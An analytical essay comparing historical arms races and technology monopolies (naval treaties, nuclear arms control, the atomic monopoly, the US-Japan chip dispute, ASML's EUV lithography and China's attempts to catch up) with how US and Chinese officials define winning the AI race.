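Before 1914, Britain and Germany had incompatible ideas of how large a navy was enough. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, wanted a fleet large enough that Britain would avoid fighting it, because Britain would lose too many ships even if it won. This did not require matching the Royal Navy. Britain, which imported much of its food by sea, wanted clear superiority. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, call this an "indefinite race", in which a country that falls behind can always catch up later.

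In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster than any earlier battleship and had many more heavy guns. It made the older ships obsolete, including Britain's own, and gave Germany a chance to restart the race from a nearly equal position. In 1909 the British government argued over whether to build four or six new battleships, then ordered eight. The two countries held talks in Berlin in February 1912. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, Britain wanted a smaller German fleet, and they reached no agreement.

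The race gradually ended anyway. Winston Churchill, the navy minister, announced in 1912 that Britain would keep a 60% lead in modern battleships, and the following year Tirpitz indicated that Germany could accept roughly that ratio. Germany needed the money for its army, which faced France and Russia. Germany's position was closer to giving up than to parity, because Britain's larger fleet could still blockade Germany, and did so from 1914.

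The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed Japan 3 tons of battleships for every 5 tons that Britain and the United States could each have, and allowed France and Italy about 1.7 tons each. The Japanese navy wanted 70% of the American total. American codebreakers were reading Japan's instructions to its delegates and knew that Japan would settle for 60%, so the American negotiators held out for it. In return, Britain and the United States agreed not to fortify new bases across much of the western Pacific. An American fleet would have had to fight a long way from a proper dockyard, which made 60% much closer to enough for Japan.

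Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the treaty worked without inspectors. Navies put their effort into what it didn't limit. It capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, and all five countries were soon building cruisers up to the size limit. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruiser numbers for the three largest navies and infuriated Japanese officers who thought 60% was too little. Those officers gained the upper hand after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. Japan gave notice in December 1934, the limits lapsed two years later, and in 1937 Japan began building a battleship, hidden behind screens, that was nearly twice the old maximum size. According to an editor's note in Prasad and Welch's essay, many people were shocked in the Second World War by how much aircraft carriers mattered compared with battleships.

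### Counting missiles

In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first agreements to limit long-range nuclear weapons, known as SALT I. One of them froze the number of missile launchers for five years and allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines and the United States 44. Nixon could accept the smaller number because the United States had better submarines, more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. Congress disliked the unequal limits and demanded equal ones in future. SALT II, signed in 1979, gave both countries the same ceiling, but Soviet troops then entered Afghanistan and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986.

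The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction, but not the warheads inside a missile. American long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s and Soviet ones roughly tripled, mostly without breaking the agreement. Putting more warheads on each missile also made a first strike look more attractive. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, an attacker with single-warhead missiles uses up two missiles for each one it destroys, but a missile with ten warheads can destroy five.

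The other 1972 agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against ballistic missiles. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after a first strike, so that side would build more to be safe. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptor missiles each, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2002, citing threats from smaller states. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new Russian weapons as the answer to American missile defences.

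| Agreement | What the parties counted | How they checked | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Notices of new ships, and ordinary observation | Numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines |
| SALT I launcher freeze, 1972 | Silos and submarine launch tubes | Satellites, which each side promised not to obstruct | Warheads, bombers |
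| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defended sites and interceptors | Satellites | Laboratory research |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | Satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year | Warheads in storage, short-range weapons, every other country |

New START inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the objects on its nose, which were covered to hide their design. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the treaty's limits.

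### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its central limits while the two countries negotiated, but President Trump turned this down (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). The American government wanted a new agreement that included China. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). A month later the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

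Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no timetable and did not mention arms-reduction talks. China has always refused three-way talks of that kind, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The Arms Control Association says the same three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

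The United States and Russia both have many warheads in storage and could load some back onto missiles. Russia's envoy in Geneva accused Washington of letting New START lapse to keep that option, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Without inspections, neither country can easily tell whether the other is reloading warheads. China's growing arsenal makes the old limits harder to restore. American planners now consider how many weapons they need against Russia and China together, not just Russia, and any increase they make for that reason also threatens Russia.

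### Is parity only a pause?

One argument against parity is that these agreements did not last. The Washington limits lasted less than fifteen years, the ABM Treaty thirty and New START fifteen. In each case at least one government decided that the terms it had accepted no longer gave it enough, or that it could do better alone. Parity also did not stop the buildup at first. By the early 1970s neither superpower could hope to disarm the other, yet the Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986. By the strict definition of an end state, the two had reached parity without ending the race.

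The evidence that parity can last comes mostly from the periods between and after the treaties. For more than fifty years, no improvement in submarines, missiles or bombers has given Washington or Moscow a first strike it was willing to rely on. The world's nuclear stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today, and Britain and France kept their arsenals small throughout. The treaties paused the race, but the tacit parity underlying them has outlasted the Soviet Union, two of the main treaties and, so far, New START.

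Nuclear parity has lasted because each side had a level of force it could regard as enough, and because much of that force would survive an attack. Pre-war Britain and Germany never found such a level. Being able to count each other's weapons mattered mainly for reducing arsenals, since a government that cannot see its rival's warheads will want to keep more of its own as insurance. Accurate counts would not help much if submarines became easy to find, because less of each side's force would then survive an attack.

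Parity also requires people to accept that a rival could destroy their country at any time, and many Americans have never accepted this. In 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" with a new kind of defence. They did not succeed, and in 2025 Trump ordered work on another national missile shield.

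## Monopoly: the atomic bomb and semiconductors

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This period is usually called the atomic monopoly, but it was too short to count as a lasting monopoly, which has to hold for decades. The Dutch company ASML comes closer. It is the only commercial maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and many analysts expect that to remain true well into the 2030s.

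In 1945, some of the people who had built the atomic bomb thought it would be as hard to copy as ASML's chipmaking machines have since proved to be.

### How long the atomic monopoly was supposed to last

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry to repeat it, and his contractors agreed. According to War on the Rocks, James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated in 1945 that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant like the one his company ran to enrich uranium for the Manhattan Project. They would need five of those years to develop the barrier, a very fine filter essential to the process. In June 1948 Groves told readers of the Saturday Evening Post that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even with complete American blueprints.

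Intelligence analysts were less confident than Groves, but they were also wrong. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. With more work, their estimates became more precise but less accurate. In July 1948, the CIA's director told President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that mid-1950 was "remotely possible" but mid-1953 was the most probable date.

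The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on special filters. This triggered the detection system's 112th alert; natural events had caused the other 111. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, according to Burr's (2009) collection of declassified documents on the test, CIA analysts had written a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet test.

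The analysts' main mistake was about uranium. The United States and Britain had secured nearly all the world's known high-grade ore, and pre-war geological surveys showed little of it in the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers made do with ore that was often only 1 or 2% uranium, and Stalin was willing to pay the high cost of using it.

The CIA had evidence of this. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for extracting uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough to make 60 tons of uranium. The analysts calculated that this implied two large plutonium reactors, but they decided on geological grounds that the Soviets could not have enough ore to supply them,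 and concluded that the programme was going badly.

Spies also helped the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Burr says espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they would presumably have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, which is within the range analysts gave in 1946 and much sooner than Groves expected.

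The Soviets also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which Steury calls an "incalculable" advantage. The Americans had worked without that certainty and had followed several routes to bomb material at once because they didn't know which would succeed. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project that showed which routes had worked.

### The Baruch Plan

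In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly if other countries accepted international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen, presented the plan to the United Nations in June. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. It would send inspectors into any country, and no member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

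The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. It proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, which at the time meant American stocks, and then discuss inspection. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was useless without Soviet consent.

The order of inspection and disarmament mattered because only one country had the bomb. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to reveal their mines and laboratories while the Americans still held their weapons. If the plan had then collapsed, the United States would have been the only country able to make bombs, with a much better list of Soviet targets. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs with no way to check whether anyone was building new ones.

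Historians disagree about whether the American offer was serious. Some blame Baruch for insisting on the veto clause, which Soviet diplomats were certain to reject. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme within two weeks of Hiroshima, and he probably wouldn't have given it up for any plan that left the Americans with bombs in the meantime.

### The case for attacking first

If the United States would not share control of the bomb, it could keep its monopoly only by stopping others from building one. Groves wrote in an early 1946 memorandum that if the country were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly power's capacity to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for a time that a threat of war might be enough to make the Soviet Union accept international control.

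Advocates of preventive war argued that the American advantage would never be greater, and that if a war with the Soviet Union was coming anyway, it would be far less terrible while only one side had atomic bombs. They made this case most loudly in 1950, after the monopoly had ended but while the Soviets still had very few weapons. That August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A few days later the Air Force suspended the general in charge of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

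Truman publicly rejected preventive war, calling it a weapon of dictators. There were also practical objections. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender. The Red Army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. NSC 68, a secret government review of April 1950, repeated this judgement and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

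The timing also worked against a preventive war. The United States didn't have enough bombs to do decisive damage until about 1950, after the Soviets had tested their own. An earlier attack would have started a long conventional war. Even after winning it, the Americans would have had to occupy the Soviet Union, or bomb it again whenever it restarted its program, to keep their monopoly. They would have had to do the same to any other country that tried to build a bomb, including Britain, an ally that tested one in 1952.

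Preserving the monopoly therefore fails the third question of the coherence test, because most people who wanted to keep it would not accept the only way to do so.

### What the Americans got from the bomb

The American monopoly on the bomb won few, if any, clear concessions from the Soviet Union. Between 1945 and 1949, the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on much of Eastern Europe, supported a coup in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States sent bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic weapons, and an airlift of food and coal saved the city. Truman later said that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

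The bomb may still have prevented something worse. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years of the war's end, and Soviet troops did not move west, though nobody can tell whether they would have without the bomb.

The events that followed the end of the monopoly are better evidence that it had mattered. According to Burr, having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950. The bomb can't have been the only reason, because communists had also just won the civil war in China and American troops had left South Korea. The loss of the monopoly was also one of the reasons for NSC 68, a US policy paper that called for an enormous increase in military spending.

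The United States kept its advantage for some years after its monopoly ended. The Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not make them in large numbers until 1953. By then both countries were working on hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic explosion to set off fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb.

In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950, largely because he expected the Soviets to build one whatever he did. Soviet physicists had been working on designs since 1948. The United States tested a device the size of a small building in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that drew part of its power from fusion in August 1953. Huntington counted this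 as a ten-month gap. The Soviets did not test a bomb of the more powerful American type until November 1955, so a stricter count gives three years. By either count, the American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter than its lead in atomic bombs.

### The contest over memory chips

In the 1980s, the United States and Japan fought over semiconductors in much the same language that governments now use about AI. A semiconductor chip is a piece of silicon carrying many tiny switches called transistors. The most common type of memory chip, DRAM, holds the data a computer is working on. One company's memory chips do much the same job as another's, so customers choose between them on price and reliability.

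American companies developed the first memory chips of this kind and dominated the market in the 1970s. Between 1976 and 1980, the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme on manufacturing better ones. In 1980 an executive at Hewlett-Packard, an American computer maker, reported that even the best American supplier's memory chips failed several times as often as Japanese ones. Japanese companies could also borrow cheaply, and they kept building factories when prices fell. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip, stopped making DRAM chips in 1985.

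| Share of world sales, by companies' home country | United States | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips (DRAM), 1978 | About 70% | Just under 30% | None |
| Memory chips (DRAM), 1986 | About 20% | About 75% | Very little |
| Memory chips (DRAM), 2025 | About 25% | None | About 70% |
| All chips, 1988 | About 37% | About 50% | Under 5% |
| All chips, 2019 | About half | About 10% | About 20% |

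American chip companies accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling below cost to drive competitors out. In September 1986 the two governments signed an agreement under which Japan would stop the dumping and open its own market. In a then-secret side letter, Japan acknowledged an American hope that foreign companies would have 20% of Japanese chip sales within five years. President Reagan decided that Japan was not keeping its word, and in April 1987 he put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics.

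The US government also paid for research. In 1987 fourteen American companies formed a consortium called SEMATECH to improve their manufacturing, and the Pentagon matched their contributions with about $100 million a year. SEMATECH soon decided it could do the most good by helping American makers of chip-making machines. It spent heavily on GCA, which had once led the world in machines that print circuits but had lost most of its customers to the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. GCA's new machine was good, but chipmakers had already built their factories around Japanese ones, and GCA closed in 1993.

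### Who got the prize

The 1986 agreement set a minimum price for Japanese memory chips. Japanese companies made large profits, American computer makers paid more for chips, and newcomers had a chance to enter the market. The South Korean company Samsung had started making memory chips in 1983, using a design it licensed from Micron, a small American firm. It had been losing money, but the shortage of 1988 made its chips very profitable. Samsung then built factories during slumps, when others were cutting back, as the Japanese had done. By 1992 it was the largest DRAM maker in the world. Elpida, the last Japanese DRAM maker, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it.

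The manufacture of other chips moved to Taiwan. Until the 1980s, a company that designed chips usually had to own a factory or use a competitor's. In 1987 Morris Chang, who had spent most of his career at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC to make only chips that other companies had designed. Taiwan's government provided about half of the money and Philips, a Dutch electronics company, about a quarter. Since TSMC sold no chips of its own, customers could show it their designs without fear of helping a rival. Design companies no longer needed factories, and every new customer gave TSMC more money and experience for making the next generation of chips. In 2025 TSMC had about 70% of the world's contract chip manufacturing and made most of the chips used for AI.

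The United States and Japan had each feared that the other would dominate the industry, but the two parts of it they considered most important went to South Korea and Taiwan. The United States still did well. Intel did far better with processors for personal computers than it ever had with memory. American companies overtook Japanese ones in total chip sales in 1993, and American firms that design chips for TSMC to manufacture now earn much of the industry's profit. It is uncertain how much the agreement and SEMATECH helped, because Intel had made its most important decision before either existed.

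### Why only ASML makes the machines

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography. A machine shines light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, and lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto the light-sensitive coating of a silicon disc, called a wafer. The factory then etches the pattern into the wafer and repeats the process for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths can print finer details. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. The best of these, immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

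EUV light is very hard to produce and control. Inside the machine, lasers hit drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn them into a plasma at about 200,000°C, which gives off the light. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror takes months to make. The machine weighs 180 tons and costs around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025).

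ASML started in 1984 as a small joint venture that Philips helped set up, and for years it was well behind the Japanese market leaders, Nikon and Canon. Its chance came partly from the quarrel between the United States and Japan. In 1997 Intel and other companies formed a consortium to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography with American national laboratories, which had done much of the early research. American officials were wary of sharing that research with the Japanese companies but let ASML join the consortium in 1999.

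ASML then spent almost two decades on the problem. It built its first working prototype in 2001, shipped test machines to researchers from 2006 and had a full prototype in 2010, but chips made with its EUV machines did not go on sale until 2019. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* emphasises that producing wafers reliably and at a profit was harder than getting light out of a machine. Nikon and Canon failed at that stage. ASML could afford to continue because Intel, Samsung and TSMC, its main customers, bought shares in it in 2012 and helped pay for the research.

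An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML buys from about 5,100 suppliers. A subsidiary of the German firm Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors. ASML owns a quarter of that subsidiary, which supplies EUV optics to nobody else. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, the San Diego company that makes the light source. A competitor would have to replace these suppliers as well as ASML.

A competitor would also need knowledge that nobody has fully written down. Engineers learn from experience to tell whether a fault in a wafer comes from the lithography machine or from one of the hundreds of other steps in making a chip. They can learn this only in a factory that runs wafers through the machine. ASML's engineers therefore worked beside TSMC's for years, and the TSMC manager responsible for EUV described the two companies as "one team".

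ASML's monopoly on EUV machines depends more on other countries than the American monopoly on the bomb did. ASML needs German mirrors and lasers, an American light source, and customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. It would rather sell to everyone. The US government cannot make an EUV machine, but it has kept them out of China by putting pressure on the Dutch government, which has to license exports.

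### China's attempt to catch up

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. Chinese companies have bought many of its DUV machines, including about 180 between 2021 and 2024, and have used them to make fairly advanced chips by printing the same layer several times. The industry calls these 7-nanometre chips, though the number names a generation and is not a measurement. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that Chinese firms made them with ASML machines stockpiled before export restrictions took effect. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and is now two or three generations further on.

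China is now making its own immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company in Shanghai that has no website. Aishengna plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The Chinese machines need more testing, and JP Morgan analysts warned that making a few is very different from making machines that run reliably for thousands of wafers.

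It is also unclear how much of these machines is made in China. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's oldest lithography company, says that more than 90% of the key components in its latest chipmaking machines are domestic (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). But according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Financial Times found that the most advanced Chinese DUV machine, made by Yuliangsheng, uses lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The Financial Times also found that the electronics company Huawei is funding suppliers and persuading factories to try their machines.

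China's EUV project is much more secret. In a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, a team that includes former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but by late that year it had not made a working chip. Reuters reported that new recruits received identity cards in false names, and that the team had taken parts from old ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries. About a hundred recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them. A camera films each desk, and the graduates receive a bonus when they succeed. People close to the project told Reuters that it could not have built the prototype without the ASML veterans. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but these people thought 2030 was more realistic.

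A Huawei executive confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Experts quoted in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubted that China would have a viable machine within a decade, and one suspected that such announcements were meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless.

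The AI Futures Project tried to forecast China's progress on EUV from ASML's. One method adds the time the whole industry needed to the date when China began. The industry took 23 years, from the consortium of 1997 to TSMC's first 5-nanometre chips in 2020. That gives 2038 if China's effort began in 2015, when the government made it a goal, or 2044 if it really began in 2021. The other method finds the ASML machine most like China's current one and counts how long ASML then took to reach commercial use. The Shenzhen prototype is roughly equivalent to ASML's test machines of 2006 to 2008, which were 12 to 14 years from commercial use.

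| Method | DUV machines making 7-nanometre chips at scale | EUV machines making 5-nanometre chips at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Time the whole industry took | 2032–38 | 2038–44 |
| Time ASML took from a similar machine | 2033–36 | 2037–39 |

These dates come from the history of one company, so they are only a starting point. China knows which approach works and can skip ASML's dead ends, such as its attempt to use xenon instead of tin. It can also hire ASML's engineers, steal some of its secrets and spend without worrying about profit. AI may speed up the research too, by an amount nobody can estimate well. But China's suppliers are much weaker than Zeiss was when ASML began. The Swiss bank UBS reached a similar conclusion by a different method, comparing China's abilities to ASML's in about 2004. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that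 UBS expects large-scale production of immersion DUV machines in two to five years but thinks EUV machines are unlikely within a decade.

### Why one monopoly has lasted longer

Groves's claim about the blueprints was badly wrong for the bomb but would be close to right for an EUV machine, because the two copies have to meet different standards. A bomb has to work once, and a government that wants one badly enough will pay a very high price for each. A lithography machine has to run all day for years with hardly any faults, or its chips will cost far more than competitors'. The first Soviet bomb was as frightening as the American one it copied, but the first Chinese EUV machine will compete with whatever ASML is selling by then.

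Japan's lead in memory chips, which lasted about a decade, shows how much a lead depends on who holds the knowledge. Samsung could license a design from an American firm and buy much the same machines that Japanese companies used, and a lot of the necessary skill came with the machines. The skill of building the best machines stayed with their makers, and in lithography the only such maker was eventually ASML.

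ASML has also faced less determined opposition. Stalin put his bomb programme ahead of almost everything else as soon as he heard about Hiroshima, while China's lithography push became comparably serious only between about 2019 and 2021. EUV chips have been on sale for seven years, and ASML's position will count as a lasting monopoly only if the more cautious forecasts are right.

Most countries had no reason to break ASML's monopoly because they could buy its machines. Nobody could buy an atomic bomb, so any government that wanted one had to build it, but a chipmaker in Taiwan or South Korea can order a lithography machine from ASML. Chinese chipmakers also bought from ASML for as long as they could. In 2023 one Chinese executive said of home-made lithography machines that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". China will still account for about 20% of ASML's sales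 in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). When Congress considered a bill to restrict those sales further, ASML's finance chief said it would speed up China's development of rival machines. He had sales to protect, but Chinese factories started testing domestic machines in earnest only after they could no longer count on getting ASML's.

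## What governments say winning in AI would mean

The American government has promised more often than any other to win in AI, but its officials have defined winning in several ways. Chinese officials mostly publish targets, and China could meet most of them whatever the United States does.

### American aims

The fullest official statement is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Three advisers to President Trump, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, opened its introduction by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They wrote that the United States had to win "just like we won the space race". The Moon race ended with a televised landing, but the advisers did not name a comparable event for AI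 or give a date.

They also set more than one goal. They say the United States must have the most powerful AI systems, lead the world in applying them and get its allies to build on American technology. The advisers thought slow adoption by large organisations was holding AI back more than any shortage of models. They asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare AI adoption by American and foreign security services, and to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects. This could help prevent another mistaken belief like the missile gap, but officials would still have to decide how large a lead is enough.

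Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said at a conference in September 2025 that "the metric is market share". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* reports his view that the race is about getting most of the world to use the American "stack" of chips, models and applications. Sacks has suggested that the US wins if 80% of the world uses American technology and loses if 80% uses Chinese technology, a threshold Kahl and Mitre quote in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

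Others in Washington have wanted the US to reach AGI first. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to and acquire AGI. Krishnan, by contrast, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

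Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cared more about how quickly the armed forces could use whatever companies built. In a January 2026 memorandum, he told them that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and considered moving too slowly a greater risk than using AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

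Trump usually equates winning with being ahead. In July 2026 he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" and that the United States was "substantially number one" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). In September he said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). He did not explain in either remark what the winner would gain.

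### Chinese aims

China's best-known target comes from a plan that its cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. Under the plan, by 2030 Chinese AI research, technology and applications should reach a world-leading level, the core AI industry should be worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time), and China should be the world's *zhuyao* centre of AI innovation. Translators usually translate *zhuyao* as "primary", which would put the United States in second place, but it can also mean "major", which would allow for several such centres.

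In August 2025 the State Council followed this with an initiative called AI Plus, which is mostly about using AI. Its targets for new AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) are more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It calls for China to have entered a new stage, an "intelligent economy and intelligent society", by 2035. Froman's *China, the United States, and the AI Race* gives similar figures, but credits them to an earlier five-year plan and adds a target of 100% for 2035, a year for which AI Plus sets no percentage.

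In its current five-year plan, released in March 2026 and running to 2030, the Chinese government says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This shows official interest in AGI, but the plan sets no deadline for it and does not commit China to a particular method.

President Xi Jinping has talked mainly about independence and practical use. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should recognise where it was behind, become self-reliant in AI chips and software, and direct its AI towards applications. That autumn he proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In his New Year message for 2026 he noted progress in home-grown chips and praised the race among Chinese companies to build better models, which was the only race he mentioned.

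The table compares these aims. Officials rarely say what their rival must do or what must remain true afterwards, so the last two columns show what each aim implies.

| Aim | What counts | By when | What the rival must do or fail to do | What must stay true afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, 2025 | Size of the AI ecosystem | No date | Stay smaller and accept American standards | The United States stays the largest |
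| Krishnan and Sacks | Share of world use, perhaps 80% | No date | Fail to win customers abroad | Customers do not switch |
| Review Commission, 2024 | Acquiring AGI | No date | Get there later | Being second is much worse, and the first AGI obeys its owner |
| Hegseth, 2026 | Speed of military adoption | 30 days for each new model | Adopt more slowly | Speed keeps making the forces stronger |
| Trump, 2026 | Being "number one" | No date | Stay behind | The lead continues |
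| State Council, 2017 | Research standing and size of industry | 2030 | Nothing, or come second, depending on the translation | Chinese research keeps up with the best |
| AI Plus, 2025 | Adoption above 70%, then above 90% | 2027 and 2030 | Nothing | The systems are worth using |
| Five-year plan, 2026 | Wide use of AI, and exploring paths to AGI | 2030 | Nothing | AI continues to help the economy |
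| Xi, 2025–26 | Self-reliance and practical use | No date | Lose its ability to cut off supplies | Home-made chips and software are good enough |

Most of the American aims require China to fail at something, but most of the Chinese aims do not require the United States to fail. Both governments could therefore announce in 2030 that they had won. The main exception is China's aim of self-reliance, because becoming independent of American chips would weaken the export controls that the United States relies on to keep its lead in chips.

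### What each kind of victory takes for granted

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation think there are five AI races rather than one: to innovate and reach AGI, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to bring it into the economy, to supply the rest of the world's AI technology, and a "race to the bottom" in which both countries cut corners on safety. They think the United States may lead narrowly in the first and is in a weaker position in the others. Both countries should try to avoid the fifth.

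Their first four races match the main types of victory in the table, and each type rests on assumptions that its supporters rarely state.

A government that wants to reach AGI first assumes it will know when someone has done so. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts this because models are improving gradually and it might not be obvious when one becomes AGI. The terms are also losing their meaning. On 28 November 2026, Trump (2026) complained that Fox News and The Wall Street Journal never say "Super Intelligence", which he considers a far more accurate name for AI. If that term already describes today's AI, it can't also define the end of the race.

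The same government assumes that it matters who reaches AGI first. Sacks once estimated that China was only three to six months behind, and Froman asks what would happen in those months to put the winner in a completely different position. The gap would matter only if the first country's AGI followed orders and the country used its lead to do something its rival could not undo. A short lead might be enough if AI began to improve itself very quickly, and Scott Alexander thinks six months would be decisive in that case. Without such rapid self-improvement, being first to AGI could bring as little advantage as being first to the hydrogen bomb did.

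Market share is easier to observe, but Sacks's threshold is hard to meet. China has about 17% of the world's people and a similar share of its economic output. If China used only its own technology, the American stack would need about 96% of the rest of the world to reach 80% overall. It could reach 80% only if Chinese suppliers failed almost everywhere abroad or China itself kept using a good deal of American technology.

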